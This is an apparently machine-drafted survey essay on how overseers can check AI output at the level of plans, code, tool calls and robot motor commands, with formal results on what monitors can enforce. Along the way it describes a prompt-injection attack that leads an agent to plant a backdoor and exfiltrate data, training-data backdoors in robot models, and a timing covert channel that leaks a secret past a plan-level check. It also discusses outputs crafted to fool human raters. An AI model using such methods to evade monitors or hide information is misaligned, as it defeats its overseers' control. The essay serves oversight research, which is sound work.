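# Overseeing AI through its plans, code, tool calls or motor commands

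## Four levels of output and what an overseer sees at each

Many AI systems now edit files, operate company software and drive robots, as well as answer questions. The AI model in such a system produces only text or numbers, which other software or machinery turns into actions. The output can be a sentence such as "take the box to the dock", a computer program, a request to a piece of software, or a stream of numbers for a robot's motors. Developers usually choose among these for performance and cost, but the choice also determines what a supervisor can read and check, and how much happens after the last point of inspection.

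A system's output level is how far its output is from the final physical or digital effect. Four levels cover most systems. A plan is a list of intended steps, in words or symbols. A program is code that the AI writes and that runs as a unit; it may contain loops, branches and many calls to other software. A tool call is one structured request to a software function, with a name and arguments. A motor command is a short vector of numbers, such as velocities or torques, that goes to a machine's actuators many times a second. Each level needs an executor to turn its output into effects. The executor is usually a second model for a plan, an interpreter for a program, a tool server for a tool call, and a motor controller for a motor command.

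Other papers divide the range of outputs differently. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sorts the outputs of robot models into eight types. Its language descriptions, code and raw actions correspond to plans, programs and motor commands, and single tool calls fall under code. The other types include sketched trajectories, images of the desired result, and latent vectors, which are internal numerical codes that the survey lists as uninterpretable. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) also covers office software, and lists structured calls alongside scripts, mouse and keyboard actions, and continuous motor control. According to this paper, structured calls gain safety from their restricted scope, while scripts allow richer control flow but bring runtime errors and the risk of running unknown code.

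An overseer is a person or system that reviews outputs, by reading them or checking them automatically, and can stop or correct them. An automatic overseer is called a monitor and may be a fixed rule or another AI model. A runtime check is a test that a monitor applies just before or during execution. Many checks need a specification, a precise statement of what the system may do. A person can spend an hour reviewing a plan, but a moving robot arm leaves only milliseconds, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a safety check can reach the right decision too late to be of use. Robot monitors already exist at several levels. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists RoboGuard, which checks plans against rules about the order of events; RoboSafe, which tests proposed actions together with recent history; and CORE, which filters the commands that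 leave the controller.

### One warehouse job, four outputs

Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch a box from a shelf and take it through a corridor to a dock. The robot must never enter the corridor while a person is in it. This rule is a safety property, meaning that any violation occurs at a definite moment in the run.

The rule has to be more precise as a specification than it is in English. Let r(t) be the robot's position at time step t and C the floor area of the corridor. A violation occurs at t if r(t−1) lies outside C, r(t) lies inside C, and at least one person is inside C at t. Under this definition, the robot doesn't break the rule if a person enters the corridor after it, which may or may not be what the warehouse manager wants. Checking the rule also requires the positions of the robot and the people at every step. These come from a world model, a machine-readable description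 of the surroundings that draws on maps and sensors.

As a plan, the job takes four lines:

1. Drive to shelf 14.
2. Pick up box 0417.
3. Drive to dock B through the corridor, waiting first if anyone is in it.
4. Put the box down at the dock.

Anybody who works in the building can review this. They would notice a wrong dock or a missing wait and could correct it by retyping a line. But they cannot tell how the robot checks that the corridor is empty, or what happens if the wait is too long. Zhong and colleagues count ambiguity among the main limits of language as an output. The executor has to resolve each ambiguity after the review.

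As a program, the same job might look like this:

```python
box = "box_0417"
goto("shelf_14")
pick(box)
goto("corridor_entrance")
waited = 0
while person_in("corridor"):
    wait(1)
    waited += 1
    if waited > 60:
        break
goto("dock_B")
place(box)
```

The program fills in details that the plan left open, and it gets one of them wrong. After about a minute of waiting, `break` ends the loop and the next line sends the robot into the corridor while the person is still there. A reviewer who knows code or an analysis tool can find this fault before the robot moves, because the code shows every branch, including any that never run. Some other faults don't appear in the code. For example, `person_in` might return "false" when its camera is dirty, or a person might step into the corridor just after the last check.

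Running without an error also proves little. *OS-Wizard* (2026) describes a system in which agents learn specialist desktop software by exploring it. When they explore without a set task, the system accepts a code action if the application reports no error, whereas a second model judges actions on the screen. The error check may be good enough for collecting practice data, but it wouldn't catch the warehouse program driving at somebody.

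With tool calls, the AI issues one request at a time and gets an answer before it issues the next. On a quiet day there are six:

```
goto("shelf_14")
pick("box_0417")
goto("corridor_entrance")
person_in("corridor")    -> false
goto("dock_B")
place("box_0417")
```

The overseer can no longer see the faulty timeout, because a record of calls contains only the branch that ran. But the record does show that the corridor was empty a moment ago, which nobody knew when reviewing the code. A monitor at the tool server could refuse `goto("dock_B")` unless `person_in` had returned "false" within the last second. That rule would also catch the faulty timeout if someone lingered in the corridor. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, provides a natural place for such rules. Arunkumar and colleagues mention lists of permitted tools, authentication and audit logs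 at this boundary between model and tools. They also describe a shift from single calls towards programs that bundle them, which moves the review back to code. The six calls still don't show which route `goto` takes, or whether the robot will stop for someone who appears halfway.

The lowest level is the stream that reaches the motors. Say the trip takes two minutes and the robot receives 20 commands a second, each with 7 numbers: forward speed, turning rate, four arm joints and the gripper. That makes 2,400 commands and 16,800 numbers, or about 40 printed pages of lines like this one:

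```
[0.80, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00]
```

Someone with the key can work out that the robot is driving forward at 0.8 metres a second, turning slightly, with its gripper shut. Nothing in the line refers to a box, a dock or a corridor. Translating the numbers into words would not help much. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives an example in which part of a cooking plan becomes "move up 22 steps, move left 23 steps, move down 23 steps, close gripper", with no reference to cooking.

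Software checks motor commands better than people do. To enforce a speed limit, a program only has to compare the first number in each command with the limit. To enforce the corridor rule, it needs a map, a person detector and the robot's position, which it can estimate by adding up speed and direction from the start of the trip. The advantage of checking at this level is that the check comes just before the robot moves. At 0.8 metres a second the robot moves 4 centimetres between commands, so a filter can order a stop almost at the doorway, whatever plan or code came before, as long as it allows for the braking distance.

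Commands like these increasingly come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's latest VLA. Li and colleagues write a VLA as a probability distribution, π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), which gives the probability of each possible action vector aₜ given the observations o up to time t and the instruction l. Developers mostly train VLAs to imitate recorded demonstrations. A VLA can compute its commands without producing a sentence or a route that a reviewer could inspect. Many VLAs produce a chunk of future commands from each observation. With chunks of ten, the warehouse robot travels 40 centimetres on one observation, and a monitor gets at most half a second of commands in advance.

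### Where the AI's freedom ends

Working systems rarely use only one level of output. In Hi Robot, an example that Zhong and colleagues use, one model writes the next subtask in plain language and a VLA turns it into movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google planning model that calls VLAs or navigation functions as tools. The model had Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fetch a packet of popcorn. In another case it acted as a monitor of the level below, halting a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and restarting it once the area was clear.

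In a stack like this, the level of an output matters less than what executes it. If the executor behind `goto("dock_B")` is conventional route-planning software with a fixed map and an emergency stop, engineers can test it beforehand, and whoever approves the call approves a known range of movements. If the executor is a VLA that receives the words "go to dock B", the call is a one-line plan, and a second learned model supplies the rest. It is therefore useful to know where the AI's choices end and fixed machinery begins. Some fixed machinery usually remains even at the lowest level, because *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) notes that motion commands still pass to downstream controllers.

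Programs vary in the same way. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) distinguishes code that calls functions built for a particular task from code that clicks on elements or screen coordinates. A script full of coordinate clicks is a program, but it is close to motor control because clicks and keystrokes are the digital counterpart of motor commands. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) similarly separates actions that imitate a person's taps, swipes and typing from actions that call software functions. In *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a screen action begins as a type, a target and a value, such as a click on a named button, and then compiles either to a call on that button or to a click at a point on the screen. For a click at a point, the log holds something like `click(412, 630)`, and an overseer needs the matching screenshot to tell whether the button there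 was "Save" or "Delete".

The prospect of better performance can lead developers to move down the levels. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests by the data company Toloka with a two-armed robot and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the harder of two object-selection tests, the model succeeded 90% of the time when it steered from camera images, against 30% for a classical control stack. When it could only pick from a menu of preset movements, which is the easiest arrangement to review, it succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler test. These results come from one company's trial on one robot. Code is still a workable output for general models, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing and running code. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61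 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, including carrying a box to a shelf.

### Two gaps, and what the overseer is looking for

Lower levels of output show less of what an action means. The semantic gap is the distance between what a monitor can observe and what the observed events mean. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that people can follow an action as the planning layer describes it, but in the operating system the same action consists of system calls and access to resources. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI agent that has to tidy up some code, finds a web page with malicious instructions while looking for documentation, and inserts a backdoor. A monitor of tool calls accurately records a successful "execute script", and a monitor of the operating system accurately records a process writing to a file, but neither record shows the attack.

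Zheng and colleagues built a tool that joins the two streams by matching the agent's text traffic to the system events that follow it, then gave the result to a second model. In one staged attack, hidden instructions led the agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. The tool merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged that the agent's actions conflicted with its stated goal. One staged attack can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that the missing information lay in the link between levels.

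The plan-action gap is the difference between a stated plan and what the lower-level outputs actually do. It can be wide even when an overseer has perfect records of both. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied VLAs that write a short text plan before they move. On the kinds of task in the training data, the text was always right, and most failures came from the movement. In their illustration, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the gripper closes on the cream cheese. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) offers a reason. The part of the system that generates movement usually receives the images and the instruction as well as the plan, so nothing in training forces it to rely on the plan. So in the warehouse, a correct third line in the plan does not by itself show that the wheels will stop.

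How much either gap matters depends on what the overseer hopes to catch. Someone who reads only the plan will miss mistakes in carrying it out, such as the gripper dropping the box or the robot turning one doorway too early. A wrong or harmful plan is easier to catch by reading the plan than by checking motor commands. If the lorry is waiting at dock A and the robot drives faultlessly to dock B, it breaks no rule about speed or corridors, so a filter on motor commands won't stop it. The error is obvious in the third line of the plan to anyone who knows where the lorry is.

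Hidden intent, an aim that the system pursues or that somebody has planted in it but that its visible output does not state, is harder to trace to one level. Li and colleagues review attacks in which someone tampers with a VLA's training demonstrations so that a trigger, such as an object in front of the camera, sets off behaviour the attacker chose. A warehouse robot with this defect could have nothing wrong in its plan, its program or its six tool calls, because the fault is in the VLA underneath. If the hidden aim were in the planner, each movement could be harmless while the choice of which boxes to move, and when, caused the damage. In both cases, whatever produced the output may have shaped it to pass inspection, which is not a problem with ordinary mistakes.

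Evidence on how well checks work at each level comes from four kinds of source. Formal results and arguments set limits that hold for any monitor of a given type. Experiments on robots, programs and software agents measure how many faults a check catches, often faults the researchers introduced. Studies of human reviewers test whether people notice problems in what they are shown. Records from coding agents, cars, aircraft and working robots cover what happened in ordinary use, usually with no comparison group.

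## What can be proved about checking each level

Computer security researchers studied what a monitor can guarantee about an untrusted program long before language models could call tools. Their results apply to AI systems at every output level, because the proofs hold however the system chooses its actions. The guarantees depend on which events the monitor observes and what it can do about them.

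### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A run is a finite or infinite sequence of events e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. Depending on the level, an event is a plan step, a line of code as it executes, a tool call or a motor command. The corridor rule is a safety property, meaning that if a run σ breaks it, there is a number n such that every run that starts with the first n events of σ also breaks it. Once the warehouse robot has entered the corridor while a person is inside, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The box eventually reaches dock B" is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies it. A robot that has delayed for an hour may still deliver the box.

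Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes a single run, so it can only apply rules that each run satisfies or breaks on its own. It can't see future steps, so it can't allow a forbidden beginning that later steps might correct, because the system might stop before taking them. Any run it rejects must be rejected after a finite number of steps. A rule that fits these conditions is a safety property. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except serving the customer, but it can't make the seller serve.

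Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. Suppose the warehouse adds a rule that the robot must never block the corridor for more than 60 seconds. A monitor that halts the robot in the corridor at second 59 causes the violation, because time keeps passing while the robot stands there. Schneider discusses the same problem with limits on waiting time. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, later corrected the original definition, which still included rules that no monitor could enforce.

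The guarantee also depends on the monitor observing every relevant action. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message. An AI agent with access to a command line can send messages in many ways, and a monitor at the tool server observes only the messages that pass through that server.

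Real monitors can often do more than halt a system. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models monitors that can also suppress actions, insert them, or do both. It requires that every run the monitor outputs obey the rule, and that a run which already obeyed it keep its meaning. If the monitor must let each acceptable action through before it considers the next, and the system can produce actions in any order, these extra powers don't let it enforce any more rules than halting does. Even a monitor that can edit freely is then limited to safety properties, because once it has changed the start of a run that looked doubtful, it can't restore the original if the run turns out to obey the rule.

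*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) describes a monitor that holds actions back, makes it appear to the program that they have happened, and releases them once they form an acceptable whole. Such a monitor can enforce a larger class of rules than one that can only halt the program, including some rules about what must eventually happen. Suppose an agent updates the warehouse's stock records, and the totals must agree after each batch of changes. The totals will disagree halfway through a batch, so a monitor that can only halt would either stop legitimate work or let a half-finished batch through. A monitor that holds the changes can write them all at once when the totals match, as databases already do with transactions.

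But the monitor can't report an email as sent while holding it back if the agent needs the reply, as Ligatti and colleagues point out, and it can't delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to AI agents whose tool calls have irreversible effects. A monitor can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment if it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must decide immediately can't, because it could let through a payment that never gets its confirmation or block one that would have.

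Output levels therefore differ in how much an overseer can hold back. A plan or program is complete before it is carried out, so an overseer can check all of it first. A monitor can hold some tool calls, such as a change to a draft document, but not others, such as a bank transfer that the next call depends on. A motor command is useless if it arrives late, so a monitor can't hold it for long.

Within these limits, a gate on tool calls can still enforce practical rules exactly. Ray describes a rule language with memory for past events and counters that only go up. It can express a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn access. An analysis tool can work out beforehand whether a set of such rules could ever block anything, which helps catch mistakes in the rules. That question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers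 it correctly in every case, if the language adds two counters that can also go down. Enforcement is no longer exact when a rule depends on meaning. For example, the gate needs a fallible judge to decide whether an email contains personal data, so the guarantee becomes statistical.

### What a checker can learn from code

A program shows every branch in advance, but Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits how far checking the code can settle what an AI will do. If a question is about a program's behaviour rather than its wording, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program in a general-purpose language.

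*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof, which relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will drive the robot into an occupied corridor. For any program M, we could write a new program that first runs M with no outside effects and then drives the robot into the occupied corridor. The new program enters the corridor exactly when M stops. Checking it would therefore determine whether M stops, which no algorithm can do for every M.

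*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that must never open a safe. Its program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared. The paper also proves that if a program breaks a prohibition, running it for long enough will reveal the violation, but that no method of checking evidence can clear every program that obeys.

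A gate at the tool server can enforce some rules that no checker can verify for arbitrary programs by reading their code. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) lists two such rules, "This agent only accesses approved APIs" and "This agent stays within its refund limit." The gate can enforce both while the program runs, by refusing calls to APIs that aren't on the approved list and keeping a running total of refunds, as long as every request passes through it.

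However, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that approving tools by name achieves little if the list includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code it receives. A forbidden program can then be passed to the interpreter as data. Approving "run Python" amounts to approving every Python program, unless something else restricts what the code can reach.

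Checkers for code get around Rice's theorem by not trying to judge every program correctly. A cautious analysis accepts only programs it can establish are safe and rejects everything else, including some harmless code. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, works this way. Another approach requires each program to come with a machine-checkable proof, and some developers now have AI models write both the code and the proof.

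A restricted language can make the question easy. The warehouse program contains one loop, and its counter ends the loop after at most 61 waits. If each command finishes and `person_in` might return anything, the program has 62 possible paths, 61 in which the corridor becomes free after 0 to 60 waits and one in which the loop gives up. A tool can check them all instantly and find the one on which the robot sets off after an answer of "true". If the AI may write only programs with bounded loops and a fixed set of commands, a checker can in principle check any of them this way, although the number of paths grows quickly with the number of branches.

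A time limit also makes every such question decidable, since one can run the program in a sandbox until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program has time to do this unless the checker takes about as long as the time limit. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with limited memory, context and running time. Whether such an agent is safe is decidable, but the problem belongs to a class for which all known general methods can take exponentially long.

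Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program among the shortest but missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest. Tests of 128 steps or more caught them all. Random programs are a poor model of what an AI writes, so these rates are weak evidence about real code. They do suggest that the obstacle matters mainly when a person or system writes code to defeat the checker. An overseer can mostly ignore it when looking for honest mistakes, but not when looking for hidden intent.

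### When approval of a plan covers what follows

Plans avoid some of these difficulties because they are small. Robotics researchers use *model checking*, which searches every state a system can reach, to check plans against rules about the order of events, written in temporal logic. Four plan steps are far easier to search than 2,400 motor commands. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that model checking can handle richer rules than runtime monitors, whose guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead, but that the number of states explodes in tasks of realistic size. It is also difficult to show that the result still holds once the robot moves.

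A map α connects the levels by turning a detailed run into a run in the plan's terms. It discards most of the motor commands and keeps the events that can be described in those terms, such as "grips box 0417" or "enters the corridor while it is empty". Let A be the set of runs that the plan allows and D the set of detailed runs that the executor can produce. The executor conforms to the plan if α(σ) belongs to A for every run σ in D. Computer scientists also say that the executor refines the plan, since it adds detail but no behaviour that the plan rules out.

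Suppose an overseer has checked that every run in A obeys the corridor rule. Any run σ of a conforming executor maps to a run in A, so α(σ) obeys the rule too. The rule therefore holds for everything the robot does, and nobody has to check it again at the level of motor commands. If an emergency stop cuts the trip short, the shortened run maps to the beginning of an allowed run. The box may never arrive, but the corridor rule still holds, because it is a safety property, and the beginning of a run that obeys a safety property obeys it too.

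The argument can fail in two ways. First, the rule may concern something the plan's vocabulary can't express. Suppose the robot must not exceed 0.5 metres a second while it carries a box. Trips at 0.4 and 0.8 metres a second both appear in the plan as "drive to dock B through the corridor", so no check on the plan can distinguish them. A limit on how hard the gripper may squeeze has the same problem. The warehouse can add speed and force to the plan's vocabulary, though each addition makes the plan longer and harder to review, or it can enforce these rules by checking motor commands.

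The other is that the executor doesn't conform. If the plan has the robot wait and the VLA drives on regardless, the run maps to something outside A, and approving the plan guarantees nothing. This was the usual failure in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Engineers may be able to prove that conventional route-planning software conforms. For a VLA, the proof would have to cover every sequence of camera images the robot might receive, and tests can only sample these.

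An overseer who can't establish beforehand that a run will conform to the approved plan can monitor it as it happens. "Never depart from the approved plan" is a safety property, as long as each departure shows up at a definite moment. A monitor can apply α during the run and halt the robot before the first step that leads outside A. The monitor still depends on the world model behind α. If the person detector misses somebody, the monitor records "enters the corridor while it is empty", and the run appears to conform.

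### Why secrecy doesn't carry over

Each rule so far has applied to one run at a time, but a rule about secrets has to compare runs. Whether a message gives away a secret depends on what the system would have sent had the secret been different, which no single run can show. Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, called such rules hyperproperties because they apply to a set of runs as a whole. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, counts robustness among the other requirements that need such comparisons.

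Suppose the warehouse agent has to send a supplier the message "ready for collection" at some minute between 5:00 and 5:09, and must keep secret whether a valuable shipment is in the building. The plan fixes the wording but not the minute. Under the plan, any of the ten minutes is possible whether or not the shipment is there, so the supplier learns nothing about the shipment from the time of the message.

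The executor then has to pick a minute. It sends the message at 5:00 if the building holds no valuable shipment and at 5:05 if it does. The plan allows both times, so the executor conforms to it, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell from the sending time whether the shipment is there. With ten minutes to choose from, each message can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Ten messages can carry up to about 33 bits, enough for a nine-digit number.

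This is the refinement paradox, which Jeremy Jacob and John McLean described in the early literature on secure systems. Removing runs from a set can't break a safety property, because each remaining run was already acceptable. It can break secrecy, because the removed runs may be the ones that left an observer uncertain about the secret. Schneider makes the same point in general terms, explaining that nothing leaks if every combination of values is possible, but a smaller set of runs may link one value to another.

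The outcome depends on how strictly one defines secrecy. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) gives two standard definitions. *Noninterference* requires that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. *Generalized noninterference* allows some randomness or free choice, but requires that for any two runs, a third run combines the public part of one with the secret part of the other. The message plan fails the strict definition because its public output can vary from 5:00 to 5:09, but it satisfies the looser one. The executor's choice removes the third runs that the looser definition requires.

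Strict noninterference survives refinement, because refinement only removes possible runs, and any remaining runs that looked the same to outsiders still do. Clarkson and Schneider show that the same holds for all safety hyperproperties, the properties whose violations can always be exposed by a finite set of finite observations. An overseer who wants to guarantee secrecy from the plan alone therefore has to make the plan fix everything outsiders can observe, including the minute at which each action happens. Otherwise the overseer has to examine the executor, for example by running it with different secrets and comparing the results.

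For AI agents, *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching single runs and which require comparing runs. For some rules that require comparison, taint tracking is a conservative substitute that works on one run at a time. The system labels data from a secret source and blocks any public output that contains labelled data, which produces some false positives. But taint tracking only follows data, and in the warehouse the message never contains the secret, which affects only when the message is sent. The paper classes rules against this kind of influence as ones that require comparing runs. Even a formal proof of secrecy may leave out timing. Pérez-Acle's definition of confidentiality, for instance, covers what a program publishes and in what order, but not when.

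### False alarms and the time to decide

These results assume perfect checks. Real checks sometimes raise false alarms, and more checks make a false alarm more likely. Suppose each check has a probability p of a false alarm, independently of the others, and any alarm stops the run. A harmless run gets through n checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a false stop is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The results for the warehouse trip, with p at 0.1%, are as follows.

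| What the monitor checks | Checks per trip | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program, once | 1 | 0.1% |
| Plan steps | 4 | 0.4% |
| Tool calls | 6 | 0.6% |
| Motor commands | 2,400 | 91% |

To bring the last figure down to 0.4%, the check on motor commands would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 600,000.

Treating the errors as independent is a big simplification, because camera images taken 50 milliseconds apart are nearly identical. A shadow that fools the detector once will probably fool it several times in a row. If errors always came in one-second blocks, the trip would contain 120 independent chances for a false alarm instead of 2,400, and the risk of a false stop would be about 11%. Ray uses the same formula for missed violations and warns that it also fails if blocking an action changes what the agent does next. In 389 paired test runs with and without a gate,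 34 attacks on the agent succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it.

False stops reduce task completion at the higher levels as well. Ray tested a gate that cut successful attacks on a tool-using agent from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes by blocking 78% of all calls. The agent's success at its real tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. *ProbGuard* (2025) reports a larger loss for an agent in a simulated physical environment. Without a monitor, the agent broke safety rules in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. With the monitor at one setting, it completed 10.42%.

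Monitors of motor commands therefore tend to correct a command and let the run continue. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the warehouse robot would get 2.4 needless corrections per trip on average. If each one delayed it by one command, the total delay would be about an eighth of a second. Control barrier functions are a common method for choosing such corrections, usually the smallest change that keeps the robot within safe limits. The monitor has to act while a safe command still exists, because no correction will help if the robot needs 30 centimetres to brake and the person is 20 centimetres away.

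Letting a gate replace one action with another doesn't let it enforce more kinds of rules. Ray proves this for tool calls, and it fits the earlier result about monitors that must pass on each action before considering the next. Correcting actions makes a safety rule easier to enforce, but it can't guarantee that a robot finishes its task, such as delivering a box. Many small corrections may even lead the robot away from the approved plan.

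A monitor can also wait for three alarms in a row before stopping the robot, which reduces the chance of a false stop in 2,400 independent checks to about 0.0002%. The real improvement would be smaller, because errors in successive images tend to occur together. The third alarm comes 100 milliseconds after the first, and a robot moving at 0.8 metres a second travels 8 centimetres in that time, so the safety margin around people has to grow by that much.

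At 20 commands a second, the monitor has less than 50 milliseconds to check each command, because reading sensors and sending the command take part of that time. This is too short for a human decision, since people take roughly 200 milliseconds just to react to a signal. A large language model usually takes even longer to assess a command, so it is too slow as well. Simple comparisons with a limit fit easily. Some predictions can also fit if the slow computation is done in advance. ProbGuard, for example, learns a model of the agent's behaviour beforehand, and its calculations then add only milliseconds to each decision.

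Holding commands back to check them more closely doesn't solve the problem either. If a monitor collected one second of commands before releasing them, the robot would be acting on images a second old, and at full speed it would have moved 80 centimetres since the camera took them. A VLA that produces its commands in chunks of ten already acts on images up to half a second old.

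## Arguments over whether a readable plan reveals what an AI intends

A formal check can only apply rules that somebody has written down. Overseers also want to know what an AI is trying to achieve, and whether its plan will have effects that nobody thought to forbid. One long-standing proposal is to build AI systems that only suggest plans, so that people can read each one and decide whether to act on it.

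### Systems that only make proposals

Holden Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, called such a system "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his review of a research group that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver ask for another.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. The argument depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the execution, and on the display step having no goal of its own. If both conditions hold, the tool may misunderstand a question, but it has no reason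 to mislead anyone.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines oracles as AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. Discussions of oracles usually assume that the system has goals, possibly bad ones, and that people must contain it. Armstrong and colleagues examined various methods of control and found considerable problems even with this narrow kind of AI. With both tools and oracles, the AI goes no further than a plan, and a person carries it out.

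Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that year that the display step is harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of possible continuations. A useful summary has to leave out almost all of that search. If the program chooses what to include by predicting what the user will believe, it is already optimising its effect on a person. Rewarding accurate forecasts doesn't remove the problem, because some forecasts come true only when people believe them, as can happen when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank.

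Current AI models also fit Karnofsky's first condition less well than Google Maps does. A language model writes both the plan and the explanation, usually without a list of scored options that a programmer could display. An overseer who stops a VLA from executing its output is left with rows of numbers. In either case, people can still veto the action, but they have to base that decision on an explanation that itself needs checking.

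### Whether people can foresee a plan's effects

In 2022, Yudkowsky made a broader case in *AGI Ruin*, a list from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) of reasons to expect very advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that people would want a plan from such an AI because they couldn't have made it themselves, so it would rely on facts they don't know. When they tried to predict its results, they would miss whatever depends on those facts. An AI that understands its situation can also choose outputs that deceive them, so a harmless appearance is weak evidence of safety. He concludes that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI, having people check it can't make it safe. MIRI's May 2025 revision keeps these points.

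In one example, people in the thirteenth century could look at a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they don't know the physics. A more detailed drawing wouldn't help them. The argument therefore applies to all four output levels, since a program or a stream of motor commands adds detail but not knowledge of how the world will respond.

The objection is strongest for plans that work through things people understand poorly, such as biology or human psychology. It is weaker for the warehouse plan if conventional software turns each line into a known range of movements. Overseers also don't always need to foresee every effect. To approve a trip to dock B, they need to rule out only a few kinds of harm, and they can often do that by checking the plan if the executor conforms to it. But restricting an AI to familiar movements also prevents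 it from carrying out the kind of plan Yudkowsky has in mind, and the objection still holds for those plans.

### A vault with a misleading camera

If people can't follow a sequence of commands, they could judge a prediction of its outcome instead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this could fail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. Many of its action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so a trained predictor generates the video that the camera would record for each possible sequence. People rate such videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best predicted rating.

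Suppose sequence a₁ stops a thief, while a₂ lets the thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake. If both produce the same video, so that v(a₁) = v(a₂), any rating based on the video must be the same for both, however carefully people watch. A search for high ratings can then find a₂ as easily as a₁, even if the AI has no wish to deceive. Extra cameras would reveal the difference between some of these pairs. Christiano and colleagues favour installing them but don't want to rely on them, since a more powerful search might find sequences that fool every sensor.

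The thought experiment is about motor commands, but the same fault can affect the other levels because it is in the summary that people see. The warehouse program has this fault when it relies on `person_in` and the camera is dirty. Similarly, a plan that ends with "the box is at dock B" may describe only what the sensors will report.

Christiano and colleagues hope to use the predictor's internal representation of events. To predict the video correctly after a theft, the predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. However, two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* answers according to the predictor's representation of what happened. The *human simulator*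 predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video, so it gives the wrong answer whenever the video would fool people. If people make mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator even fits the data better.

One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator answers "yes" both times when two videos look the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explain how a reporter could get around this by picking at random among the situations that fit the video. The center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes testing whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason as in cases without tampering. The announcement *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case and left open whether it would come up in practice. The vault is a thought experiment, so it can show that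 a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

### Easier checks, smaller steps and approval in advance

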